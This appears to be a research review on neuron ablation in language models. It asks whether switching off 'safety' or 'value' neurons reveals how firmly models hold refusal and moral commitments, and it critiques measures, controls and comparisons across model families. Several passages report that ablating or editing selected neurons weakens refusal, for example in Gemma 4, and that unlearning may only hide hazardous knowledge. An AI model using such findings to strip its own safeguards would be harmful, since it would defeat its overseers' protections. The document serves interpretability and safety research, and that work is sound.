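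Differences between Gemma generations don't isolate the effect of architecture either. Liu and colleagues say that Gemma 3 has a different architecture that permits ablation, but they don't identify the feature responsible. Elsewhere they describe Gemma models in general as having the second normalisation. Of the three generations, Gemma 3 is the only one in which their ablation weakened refusal. The view that stronger alignment withstands more ablation would also predict this result, because *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that safety declined in Gemma 3, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes major safety improvements over earlier Gemma models.

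### The conflict over Gemma 4

Li and colleagues' results challenge the claim that Gemma 4 protects refusal from neuron ablation. They found 123 safety neurons in the largest Gemma 4 model, and ablating them lowered its refusal rate for direct harmful requests from 98.4% to 71.7%. However, the two studies' tests differed in nearly every respect.

| | Liu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
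| Model | Gemma 4, size not stated | Gemma 4 31B |
| Units | Feed-forward neurons | Feed-forward gate and up values, attention channels |
| Number ablated | 50 | 123 |
| Method | Set to zero | Set to the average on harmless requests |
| Outcome | Refusal margin at the start of the answer | Refusals as judged by GPT-4o |
| Result | No loss | 27-point drop |

Model size could explain part of the conflict. Gemma 4 comes in five sizes, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues may have tested a smaller one. Only the two smallest have an extra set of token vectors for each layer. But Google DeepMind reports that all five normalise before and after each block. If this normalisation protects refusal, it should have done so in the 31-billion-parameter model too.

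The choice of units probably matters more. Li and colleagues' search included attention, but most of the units they found in Gemma 4 were gate values in the middle feed-forward layers. Liu and colleagues also searched the feed-forward layers, but signed importance in its plain form leaves out what later layers do, so a middle-layer neuron that detects harm can get a low score even if it matters a lot. Their corrected formula for Gemma should capture such indirect effects better, but it estimates them from small changes in activation, which may not predict what happens when a neuron is switched off entirely.

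The conflict is harder to explain because the two studies measured different outcomes. One would expect the margin to be the more sensitive measure, since it can fall without any answer changing, but it stayed the same in one study while many answers changed in the other. Li and colleagues also selected their units by how much they lowered the probability of a refusing first word, which is close to what the margin measures.

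The most likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues ablated neurons that Gemma 4 doesn't depend on for refusal. Their result of zero would then be due more to how they searched for neurons than to the model itself. Li and colleagues' result is also limited, since the same ablation reduced refusals on the Do-Not-Answer questions by only 2 points. Ablating both sets of units in one Gemma 4 model, and measuring the margin and the judged refusals, would show which explanation is right.

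## Whether values have neurons of their own

All three views assume that the units researchers switch off carry the value being tested. But a unit can affect a moral answer without being specific to morality. It might register whether any outcome is good or bad, respond to the topic of the question, or make the model more willing to take sides. Ablating such a unit would weaken the value as measured but reveal little about how firmly the model holds it.

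### Moral judgment and other kinds of judgment

The unfinished sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" describes a moral matter, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A unit that changes how the model completes it could be responding to any of these. Liga and colleagues separated these possibilities with 227 pairs of short phrases. In 80 pairs the phrases differ morally, like comforting and mocking a crying child. In 107 they differ instead in prudence (inspecting the tent before a camping trip, or forgetting to), etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence. In the other 40, one phrase describes something better than the other does, but neither concerns anyone's conduct. Five annotators who did not know the purpose of each pair rated a longer list, and the researchers kept only the pairs that at least four annotators read as intended.

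The units in this study were attention heads, not neurons. In each of 14 models, Liga and colleagues had already picked ten heads that affected moral answers much more than answers about neutral matters. To measure a head's effect on a new pair of phrases, one better than the other, they ran the model on the worse phrase, replaced the head's output with its output from the better one, and recorded how much the model's verdict changed. They then calculated the ten heads' share of the total effect of all heads. Heads that specialise in morality should have a larger share on moral pairs than on pairs about prudence or manners.

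The ten heads did not matter more for moral pairs than for pairs about other norms. When the phrase ended in "is morally", their share on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other pairs (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). When it ended in plain "is", the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the heads mattered slightly less for morality.

Ablation led to the same conclusion. The table shows how much of each model's preference for the better phrase disappeared when Liga and colleagues replaced the ten heads' output with its average. The figures are medians over the 14 models.

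| Prompt | Loss on moral pairs | Loss on other norms |
|---|---|---|
| Two example sentences, then "[phrase] is morally" | 23% | 28% |
| Two example sentences, then "[phrase] is" | 18% | 21% |
| "[phrase] is" alone | 24% | 22% |
| A plain question: good or bad? | 30% | 35% |
| "[phrase] is socially" | 37% | 35% |
| A choice between the two phrases | 24% | 21% |

Removing the heads also had an effect on sentences that Liga and colleagues had not written. In 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday conduct, it shrank the gap between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour by over a third, far more than removing random heads did.

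The last row of the table is less certain than the others. When the model had to choose between option A and option B, removing the ten heads had a larger effect than removing any random set in only six or seven of the 14 models, and in two instruction-tuned models it strengthened the preference. Hu and colleagues' dilemmas are closer to this format than to filling in a missing adjective. Some models may therefore use different parts to choose between actions than to supply the word "wrong".

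The heads seem to respond to whether something is good or bad, with extra weight when a person is involved, and may not be specific to norms. Their share was about a fifth larger for pairs about conduct than for pairs about things. Liga and colleagues then wrote pairs in which something good or bad merely happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads' share on these pairs was the same as on pairs about conduct.

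The ten heads account for only about a quarter of the preference, so a more specifically moral component could lie elsewhere in the network. Liga and colleagues also gave the instruction-tuned models plain text without the chat format, and they did not measure refusals.

### A small moral remainder

Liga and colleagues found some neurons that affect moral verdicts more than verdicts about other norms. In each layer, they took the 25 neurons whose response differed most between moral pairs and pairs about other norms, replaced their activations with averages, and tested the model on pairs they had not used to select the neurons. In four models, all Llamas, this weakened moral verdicts by 5 to 9% and changed the other verdicts by no more than 3%. This effect appeared only when the prompt did not contain the word "morally".

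Even this remainder may reflect subject matter. Liga and colleagues wrote 23 "twins", which describe the same act but differ in who bears the consequence, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or without fastening your own. Most people would call the first a moral failing and the second imprudent. Switching off the supposedly moral neurons weakened both verdicts about equally, except in the two largest Llama models, where the moral verdict fell one or two points further. The neurons responded more to the situation, such as a person at risk in a car, than to the moral standard.

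The hidden state also has a direction that corresponds to moral words. Removing it weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models tested, and weakened other verdicts less or not at all. The units that every kind of judgment shares are much more influential. In the later layers, largely the same neurons shifted when a moral pair turned from acceptable to unacceptable as shifted for other norms, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.94. Adding one common direction to the hidden state moved moral, prudential and descriptive verdicts in all 14 models.

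The models' completions distinguish morality from manners. When completing "[phrase] is a matter of", the models favoured the annotators' standard over the other four for 81 to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. A classifier also identified the standard from the output of the ten heads with 83% accuracy, but it did just as well with ten random heads. As with Wei and colleagues' probes, high accuracy therefore provides little evidence about what the heads do.

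A researcher could therefore report two very different sensitivities for one Llama model. It would look robust if they ablated the neurons specific to morality, which would leave over 90% of its moral preference intact, and more fragile if they ablated the general heads, which would remove about a quarter of the preference. Both figures would be correct, but only the first concerns morality specifically rather than judgment in general, and the seatbelt test makes even that doubtful.

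### Why so many units look moral

Units that respond to moral text are easy to find, usually because of the text chosen for comparison. When Liga and colleagues compared pairs of moral sentences with pairs of neutral ones about things like the weather, 442 of the 512 attention heads in the smallest Llama had significantly different effects on the two. Averaged over all heads, the effect was 2.25 times as large on the moral pairs. When they instead used comparison pairs about other norms, with the same closing words, the ratio fell to 1.03, so almost all of the difference had come from the wording or the neutral subject matter.

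The learned features that many researchers prefer to neurons had the same weakness. In that model, 91 features had appeared to separate moral from neutral prompts. Their average activation on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when Liga and colleagues replaced the final "morally" with "typically". On neutral prompts, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when they added "morally" to the end. These features would therefore respond even to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", which describes nothing of moral concern.

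A search for value neurons that only compares a value with its opposite, or harmful requests with harmless ones, may instead find neurons that respond to the prompts' wording or handle that kind of judgment on any subject. To rule this out, the search needs a third set of prompts that uses the same words and calls for the same kind of judgment about something other than values.

### Neurons for single values

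Most of the evidence for value-specific neurons comes from editing experiments, which strengthen or weaken neurons instead of removing them. When Su and colleagues amplified the neurons for openness to change in Llama 3.1 8B and suppressed the opposing ones, the model's answers scored 4.68 out of 5 for that value. The reverse edit lowered the score to 2.21. Editing as few as ten of the neurons had some effect, which grew steadily up to fifty, while editing random neurons had hardly any effect.

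But random neurons are a weak control. Su and colleagues also tried neurons chosen by a method for finding neurons tied to particular tasks, not values. Editing those moved the same rating between 2.35 and 4.42, a range 84% as wide as the one from editing the value neurons. They also don't report whether editing the neurons for one value changed the ratings for the other three. Neurons for all four values clustered around the same middle layers, so without that test it is hard to tell whether these are four sets of value neurons or one set that affects how opinionated the answers are.

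Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, using ten values from the same psychological theory, including achievement, power, security and benevolence. For each value, they trained a probe on the hidden state and selected the 3% of middle-layer neurons whose output vectors aligned most closely with the probe's direction or its opposite. They increased a neuron's activation by up to 100% whenever it pushed towards the value, and reduced it by up to 100% whenever it pushed against the value. They then asked the model 100 questions per value, such as whether someone should aim for a partnership at her firm or make an exciting career change, and had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether each answer favoured the value.

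In Llama 3 8B, the share of answers that favoured achievement rose from 6% to 52%. Editing the same number of random neurons changed the model little. The average score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 65.7% to 64.1%.

To see whether the effect stayed within one value, Yang and colleagues measured what they call leakage:

leakage from A to B = (rise in B after editing A's neurons) / (rise in B after editing B's own neurons)

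Suppose editing the achievement neurons raises the power score by 12 points, and editing the power neurons raises it by 30. The leakage from achievement to power is then 12/30, or 0.4. The measured average over all pairs of values was 0.402, so editing one value's neurons changed another value about two fifths as much, on average, as editing the other value's own neurons did. The ten sets of neurons are therefore partly separate but far from independent.

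Yang and colleagues emphasise a more favourable comparison, with an earlier method that adds a direction to the whole hidden state and had a leakage of 0.673. They attribute the improvement to working with neurons, and describe the two methods as having comparable effects on the target value. But for achievement, at least, the neuron edit raised the value by 46 points and the earlier method by only 22. Leakage is the spill divided by that rise, so a spill of 10 points into achievement would count as 0.22 for the neuron edit and 0.45 for the earlier method. Part of the lower leakage may therefore come from a stronger effect on the target rather than from less spill.

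Most of the spill stayed among values that the theory groups together, such as achievement and power. This could mean that related values share neurons. It could also come from the questions, because advice to pursue a promotion expresses both achievement and power, so strengthening either value in a model would lead it to give that advice.

Some of the effect may come from neurons that make the model readier to answer "yes". All four of the questions that Yang and colleagues print ask whether someone should do the thing that fits the value, so such a neuron would raise the score for every value and would also show up as leakage. The judge did not count answers that weighed the pros and cons, which helps to explain why the unedited model favoured achievement in only 6% of cases. General agreeableness can't explain the whole effect, because it wouldn't favour related values over others, but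 it is a reason to doubt that all 46 points are specific to achievement.

Neither study provides much evidence about what happens when the neurons are switched off. Leakage counts only increases in other values and sets any fall to zero, but an ablation study has to measure falls. The closest evidence is still Hu and colleagues' grid, in which the largest drops mostly occurred where the neurons and the stories belonged to the same value. The seatbelt twins suggest that this could happen without value neurons, because neurons that respond to the situation in a story would produce the same pattern.

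### Values that share neurons

Developers usually train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and these values conflict whenever a user asks for something dangerous. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* studied this conflict in 54 small reward models, which score answers during alignment training. Some learned to prefer helpful answers, some harmless ones, and some both. The study listed the 10% of neurons most active for each value. About half of the neurons on at least one list were on both, compared with 30% for random lists with the same distribution over layers.

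The shared neurons had by far the largest effect. In the models trained on both values, zeroing them lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Zeroing the neurons that were on only one list lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Part of this gap arises because an overlap of one half makes the shared group about twice as large as either of the others. The selection rule may matter more, because neurons that are highly active on both kinds of text are probably highly active on most text, and zeroing them would harm a model whatever its values.

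In a second result, switching off the harmlessness neurons in a harmlessness-trained model made it worse at harmlessness and slightly better at helpfulness, and the helpfulness-trained models showed the reverse. This looks like strong evidence that the two values oppose each other inside the model, and the paper concludes that each set of neurons also suppresses the other value.

Its detailed figures support a simpler reading, that ablation moves the models towards guessing. Seventeen of the tests offer two answers, so guessing would score 50%. Ablation lowered the harmlessness model's average accuracy on every one of these tests where it had scored above 50% and raised it on every one where it had scored below 50%, and the same is true of the helpfulness model. For example, the harmlessness model fell from 99% to 71% on requests that a model should refuse, and rose from 6% to 33% on requests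 that sound alarming but deserve an answer. Its average over the two tests stayed at 52%, so it had lost much of its preference for refusals without becoming more helpful. A move towards guessing also fits the paper's observation that the scores shrank towards zero.

The paper's better evidence for a conflict comes from copying activations instead of deleting them. The experiment copied activations from the helpfulness model, and then from the harmlessness model, into the shared neurons of a model trained on both values. The two interventions tended to move that model's accuracy on harmlessness tests in opposite directions. On a scale from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always the same), the agreement between their effects was −0.50, compared with 0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tests, it was close to zero for both shared and random neurons. A similar experiment by Chen and colleagues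 makes the conflict more credible, because intervening on shared neurons made full language models more helpful but less safe.

If one neuron serves two values, switching it off can't test either value alone. Refusals might fall because the model is less averse to harm or because it is more inclined to help, and a researcher couldn't tell which from the refusal rate alone.

The neurons most clearly linked to a value may also explain only a small part of what alignment training did. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024) found that only 31.8% of the drop in toxicity after direct preference optimisation came from turning down the few neurons that promote toxic language, which had been the accepted explanation. Most of the rest came from changes spread across other groups of neurons, some of which wrote less in the toxic direction while others wrote against it. Ablating the toxic neurons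 in a model that hasn't had this training would therefore reproduce less than a third of the change.

### The dispute over neurons as units

These questions depend on an older one, which is whether a single neuron does anything definite enough to name. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Some neurons respond to unrelated inputs, and the best-known example, from an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores several concepts in each neuron. Switching off such a neuron to test a value would also disrupt the unrelated concepts stored in it.

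In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the original examples, counts a neuron's positive and negative sides separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these sides had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy" and during training came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job.

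The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. Given only a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. Using the descriptions to predict strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons combine unrelated functions, and they studied only one model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters expects some of the work to carry over to other models, but notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories can check this on systems whose designs are secret.

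Inneratom-ai, whose study found that larger models need many more neurons, also questions how few Goodfire's test model needs. That model has a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token to a few specialised feed-forward blocks and one that is always on. Tigges and colleagues left the always-on block untouched, and including it raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under their rule from 8% to about 18%. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90% figure, which is about what each neuron does rather than how many a model uses. Inneratom-ai had not yet tested Cammarata's claim.

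The most important finding for ablation comes from Shone and Dunlap, who favor neurons as the unit of analysis. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Those neurons were interpretable, and most represented something related to the fact. Neurons can therefore be easy to interpret even when many are involved. Even if Goodfire is right about every neuron in a model, a commitment to honesty could still depend on thousands of them.

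Shone and Dunlap also tested methods meant to make models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Similarly, a model that no longer expresses a value after an ablation may still contain most of what produced it.

### How to read a loss

How much an ablation can reveal about a value depends on which of these accounts is right. If each value had its own neurons, a model that lost more support for equality than for integrity after an ablation would hold equality less securely. The evidence that values have their own neurons is thin, and none of it rules out the possibility that these neurons respond to a topic instead.

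The view that moral and non-moral judgments share machinery is better supported. If they do, a loss of moral preference means little without a second test on non-moral verdicts. Switching off Liga and colleagues' ten heads reduced the models' moral preference by 23%, but it reduced their preference on prudence, manners, taste and evidence by 28%, so there was no specifically moral loss.

The mechanisms that produce moral judgments mostly form before alignment training, so there is little reason to expect more of that training to make these judgments easier or harder to remove. A correlation between how strong moral judgments are and how sensitive they are to switching off neurons would more likely reflect differences in pre-training.

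If values are spread over many interpretable neurons, an ablation that has no effect is unreliable evidence, because removing fifty of the five thousand neurons that a value depends on would leave nearly all of them in place.

Refusal does not fit any of these accounts well. It has the best evidence for dedicated neurons, but in Qwen3-4B those neurons mainly control the wording of the answer, and Reblitz-Richardson found that most of what causes a refusal lies outside a model's representation of moral matters. Refusal therefore reveals less than other behaviours do about whether the model judges harm to be wrong.

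## How to measure sensitivity and compare model families

Even when researchers have found the right neurons, the measure they choose can change which of two models looks more fragile. A strongly aligned model can lose much of its refusal margin while its refusal rate barely changes, because the rate reflects only how often the margin is above zero.

### One ablation, two rankings

Suppose refusal margins average 6 in model A and 2 in model B, and in both they follow a bell curve across prompts with a standard deviation of 2. If each model refuses whenever its margin is positive, then

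refusal rate = Φ(average margin / standard deviation)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its centre. A's average margin is three standard deviations above zero, so A refuses 99.9% of harmful requests. B's is one standard deviation above zero, so B refuses 84.1%. The table shows three things an ablation might do to them, with losses calculated from unrounded rates.

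| Effect of the ablation | Refusals in A | Points lost | Refusals in B | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 3 from every margin | 99.9% to 93.3% | 6.5 | 84.1% to 30.9% | 53.3 |
| Removes half the average margin | 99.9% to 93.3% | 6.5 | 84.1% to 69.1% | 15.0 |
| Removes the whole average margin | 99.9% to 50.0% | 49.9 | 84.1% to 50.0% | 34.1 |

In the first row, both models lose the same amount of margin, but B loses eight times as many refusals. In the second, A loses more margin than B (3 versus 1) but fewer refusals. A loses more refusals than B only when ablation removes more than about 78% of the average margin.

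This could reconcile the first two views. A more strongly aligned model withstands ablation better than a weaker one if the ablated neurons supply a fixed or modest part of the margin, because it has more margin left. But if those neurons supply nearly all of the margin, the strongly aligned model is easier to disturb, because both models fall to the same level and the stronger one falls further.

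The different measures alone could also explain the disagreement. Hu and colleagues average the percentages a model writes down, which have no threshold and so behave more like margins. Li and colleagues count refusals, and half of their models start within about three points of 100%. If an ablation removed the same moderate fraction of every model's commitment, strong models would look fragile in the first study and robust in the second.

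The ceiling probably explains part of Li and colleagues' result, because converting their ten models' refusal rates to standard deviations weakens the rank correlation between initial refusals and the loss from −0.8 to about −0.5. That conversion assumes bell-shaped margins, and near 100% it depends on very few prompts. A direct test would measure margins and refusals in the same models, and would have to divide each margin by its standard deviation because logit scales differ between families.

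A lower refusal rate can also mean that a model has become less cautious in general, without becoming worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates these possibilities with signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, F is the share of harmless ones, and z is the inverse of Φ, then

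separation = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones before ablation, and 84% and 2% afterwards. Its refusal rate on harmful requests has fallen by 14 points, but the separation is still 3.05. Only the threshold for refusing has risen, from −0.53 to 0.53, so the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before. Studies that test only harmful requests can't show whether refusals fell because the threshold rose or because the separation shrank.

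### Self-repair

Self-repair reduces the loss that researchers measure. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they ablated one attention layer, another often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training and might encourage backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a network compensates for the loss of a single attention head. They calculated how much a head adds directly to the logit of the correct next token, then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded how far the logit fell. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. On ordinary text, the network compensated for many heads in later layers, but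 the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the network overcompensated and the prediction improved.

Some of this repair comes from normalisation rather than from a backup component. Before calculating its final scores, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda think this may account for 30% of the self-repair they measured. When they zeroed one head in a small model, the amplification occurred on every token they examined. When they instead substituted output from other text, it occurred on 91% of tokens. Model families that normalise the stream differently, as Gemma does, may therefore compensate by different amounts for reasons unrelated to alignment.

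Backup heads can hide almost all the damage from an ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in GPT-2 small, where the model reads that Mary and John went to a store and John gave someone a drink, and then has to name Mary. Ablating the three heads that normally supply the name lowers the margin between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating those eight as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

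Gong and colleagues prove that measuring single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from a component that does nothing. They instead measure each candidate's effect with and without the main heads, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows when those heads are removed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backups, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The score fell to about 0.40 when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

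A model that keeps refusing because backup components compensate for the ablated neurons is robust to that ablation. However, a second round of ablation could reverse a ranking of models based on the first.

### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (October 2026) argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that researchers have misunderstood self-repair because they don't control how strongly they intervene. They asked four models from different families whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

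They then placed every possible intervention on such a neuron on one scale. Let a be the neuron's activation on a statement, a′ its activation on the paired statement, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the activation to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it would have had on the opposite statement. If the activation is 5 on the original statement and 1 on its opposite, zero ablation is a dose of −1.5, somewhat more than a full reversal. If the activations are 5 and 4, zero ablation is a dose of −9. Replacing the activation with an overall average of 3 would give a dose of 0 in the first case and −3 in the second. The same procedure can therefore give a much larger dose on one prompt than on another, and researchers usually don't know which prompts get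 the larger dose.

Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose and measured how much other components contributed to the correct verdict. For 68 of the 81 components they tested, the contribution changed roughly linearly between doses of 1 and −1. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at other doses with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. Most of these components opposed the main neurons. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B contributed −2.1 in the intact model, which worked against the correct verdict, but its contribution rose to +3.9 as the dose fell.

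Ahmad and colleagues conclude that such components were already acting as counterweights to the main neurons, and that ablation releases them rather than switching them on to replace what is missing. A straight-line response to increasing damage supports this explanation over a backup that stays off until the damage passes some threshold. They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. However, the interventions differ, because giving a neuron its opposite value doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, while deleting an attention head usually does.

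The evidence covers only one kind of question and one word of the answer, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not extend to longer answers. They also chose components whose output vectors promote or suppress words about truth, so the high proportion of counterweights may not be typical. These limits don't affect the point about doses, which follows from the arithmetic. Two families can lose different shares of their refusals after zero ablation just because zero is further from the neurons' normal range in one of them.

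### Zero or mean ablation

Two papers differ on whether mean ablation or zero ablation gives steadier results, and neither shows that one method is steadier in general. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, results varied more with mean ablation across the small models. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found more variation with zero ablation in two Llama models, mainly because of a severe test that zeroed every attention head except the selected ones.

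The difference between the methods also depends on the model family, which matters more for comparisons. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the units that responded most to various grammar rules and compared the accuracy lost under each method. The correlation between the two sets of losses was at least 0.988 in Llama, Mistral, Falcon, Phi and DeepSeek models, but 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2. Average activations in the five families with high correlations are very close to zero, so the two methods do almost the same thing. GPT-2's averages are often well away from zero.

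Neurons selected for their strong response to harmful requests may not have typical averages, so even in Llama the two methods could give different results for safety neurons. Li and colleagues rejected zero ablation because it can push a model into states it never normally reaches. They instead replaced neurons' activations with their averages and compared the activation vector before and after, a check that other researchers could copy. The vector's overall size changed by less than 0.5% on average, and its direction also changed little in the three models where they measured it.

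Within one model, conclusions about which components matter usually hold under both zero and mean ablation. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five attention heads important for mathematics from Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 41 points with zero ablation and 36 with mean ablation, while other abilities fell by 1 point with either. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ablating the neurons for one kind of task in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model always harmed that kind more than others, whether their activations were replaced with zeros, averages or activations from a contrasting prompt.

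The size of a loss is less stable across methods. In GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) found the same most important group of components with both methods, but the strength of the effects depended on the method. The choice of replacement value can also matter when changing weights instead of activations. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) got nearly the same results from replacing weights with the average of their whole matrix as from replacing them with zeros, but using averages for single rows or columns made the models' writing more variable. A study that only identifies which neurons matter can probably use either method, but one that ranks model families by the size of their losses should report both.

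### Neurons that matter only together

Some groups of units are essential only as a whole. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models from five families for the smallest set of units whose removal would make each model unable to write. Most of these units were in the last matrix of the feed-forward block, whose output is added to the residual stream, so they are not hidden units.

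In two small Llama models, they switched off every combination of the four critical units and measured perplexity.

| Units switched off | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

The search method guarantees some of this pattern. Qin and colleagues added units in order of importance until perplexity had risen at least tenfold, so the search would have stopped at the first three units if they had caused a collapse. But the method did not guarantee the size of the final jump or the mild effect of the other groups of three, so these results are good evidence that the effects of units can be far from additive. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effects of pairs of refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B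 were nearly additive.

A sharp threshold makes it risky to compare families after ablating the same number of units. Among Qwen2.5 models, the critical set had 3 units at 0.5 billion parameters, 45 at 32 billion and 3 at 72 billion. Ablating ten units chosen this way could destroy one model and hardly affect another, and the ranking might reverse if fifty were ablated.

These units are not specific to values. Qin and colleagues found that removing them from the three largest models they examined reduced scores to zero on seven tests, ranging from coding to factual questions. They also found the same units in fine-tuned versions of a model. If a search for safety neurons happened to include all of these units, switching off the neurons it found would make any commitment look extremely fragile.

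### Separate prompts and better controls

When researchers rank hundreds of thousands of neurons on a small set of prompts, some will rank highly by luck. If they test the ablation on the same prompts, they count that luck as an effect, and the problem gets worse with fewer prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* avoided this by selecting components on 1,000 examples of a task and measuring the loss on 200 others.

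The same study found a more basic problem with lists of neurons, which is that the neurons contributing most to the answer mostly differ from one example of a task to the next. It listed the top 10% of neurons for each example, and the neurons on at least half of a task's lists typically made up only about 4% of each list. If refusal works in a similar way, a single list of safety neurons would miss most of the neurons involved in any particular refusal. However, the tasks were things like addition and science questions, and refusals may be more uniform because so many begin with the same words.

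For its controls, the study ablated an equal number of random components of the same kinds and calculated

necessity = (accuracy after random ablation − accuracy after targeted ablation) / accuracy before

If a model scores 80% before ablation, 76% after random ablation and 52% after targeted ablation, necessity is 0.30. Subtracting the random loss matters when models differ in how well they tolerate damage in general. One random set isn't enough. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) damaged models to imitate the errors of people with aphasia. When different units were zeroed, the standard deviation of the results was 23.6% of their average.

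Even a good random control is easy to beat. In *Breach in the Shield*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored parameters by how much small changes to them would affect a model's predictions. Removing 5% of Qwen2.5's parameters at random hardly changed its accuracy on geography questions, but removing the highest-scoring 1% could reduce accuracy to below chance. Neurons that serve every task would therefore look important for refusal if researchers compared them only with random neurons.

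A stronger control is to ablate neurons that matter equally for something else. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ablated attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks that it had found to matter for one task. This harmed that task by only 0.7 points more, on average, than ablating the components found for another task. Individual neurons were much more specific to their task. In both cases, ablating the targeted components generally did more harm than ablating random ones, so only the comparison with other tasks revealed this difference in specificity.

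Tests of general ability can also miss damage if the model doesn't have to write anything. Badkur and Dak added random noise to one attention layer of Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on MMLU. The model retained 47% of its original performance when they compared the scores it gave to the possible answers, but only 4% when it had to write out its answer. In the written version, 93% of its responses contained no answer they could extract. The refusal margin has the same weakness, since a model could keep a large margin and still write nonsense.

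### Random weight noise

Researchers can make small random changes to all of a model's weights instead of removing selected neurons. This doesn't require locating neurons, so it doesn't favour model families that suit a particular search method.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested four models that originally refused between 97.5 and 99.8% of harmful requests. They chose a random direction in the space of all weights, moved each model along it in steps, and counted refusals. Each model kept refusing up to some distance from its original weights, then abruptly stopped. They call the region where a model keeps refusing the safety basin. General ability declined more gradually.

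If researchers only count refusals, a steady loss of margin can look like a sudden break in the commitment itself. In the earlier example, subtracting 3 from model A's margins three times in a row would lower its refusal rate from 99.9% to 93.3%, then to 50% and then to 6.7%.

Peng and colleagues also gave each model a single score by averaging its safety over noise of different sizes. Llama 3 8B scored highest, followed by Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The models that had refused most often scored better, but four models provide only weak support for the second view. Differences in system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's request) weaken that support further. Each model used its own default prompt except Llama 3, which has none and used Llama 2's. Peng and colleagues found that Llama 2's prompt makes every model safer, so the two highest-ranked models both had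 an advantage that didn't come from their weights.

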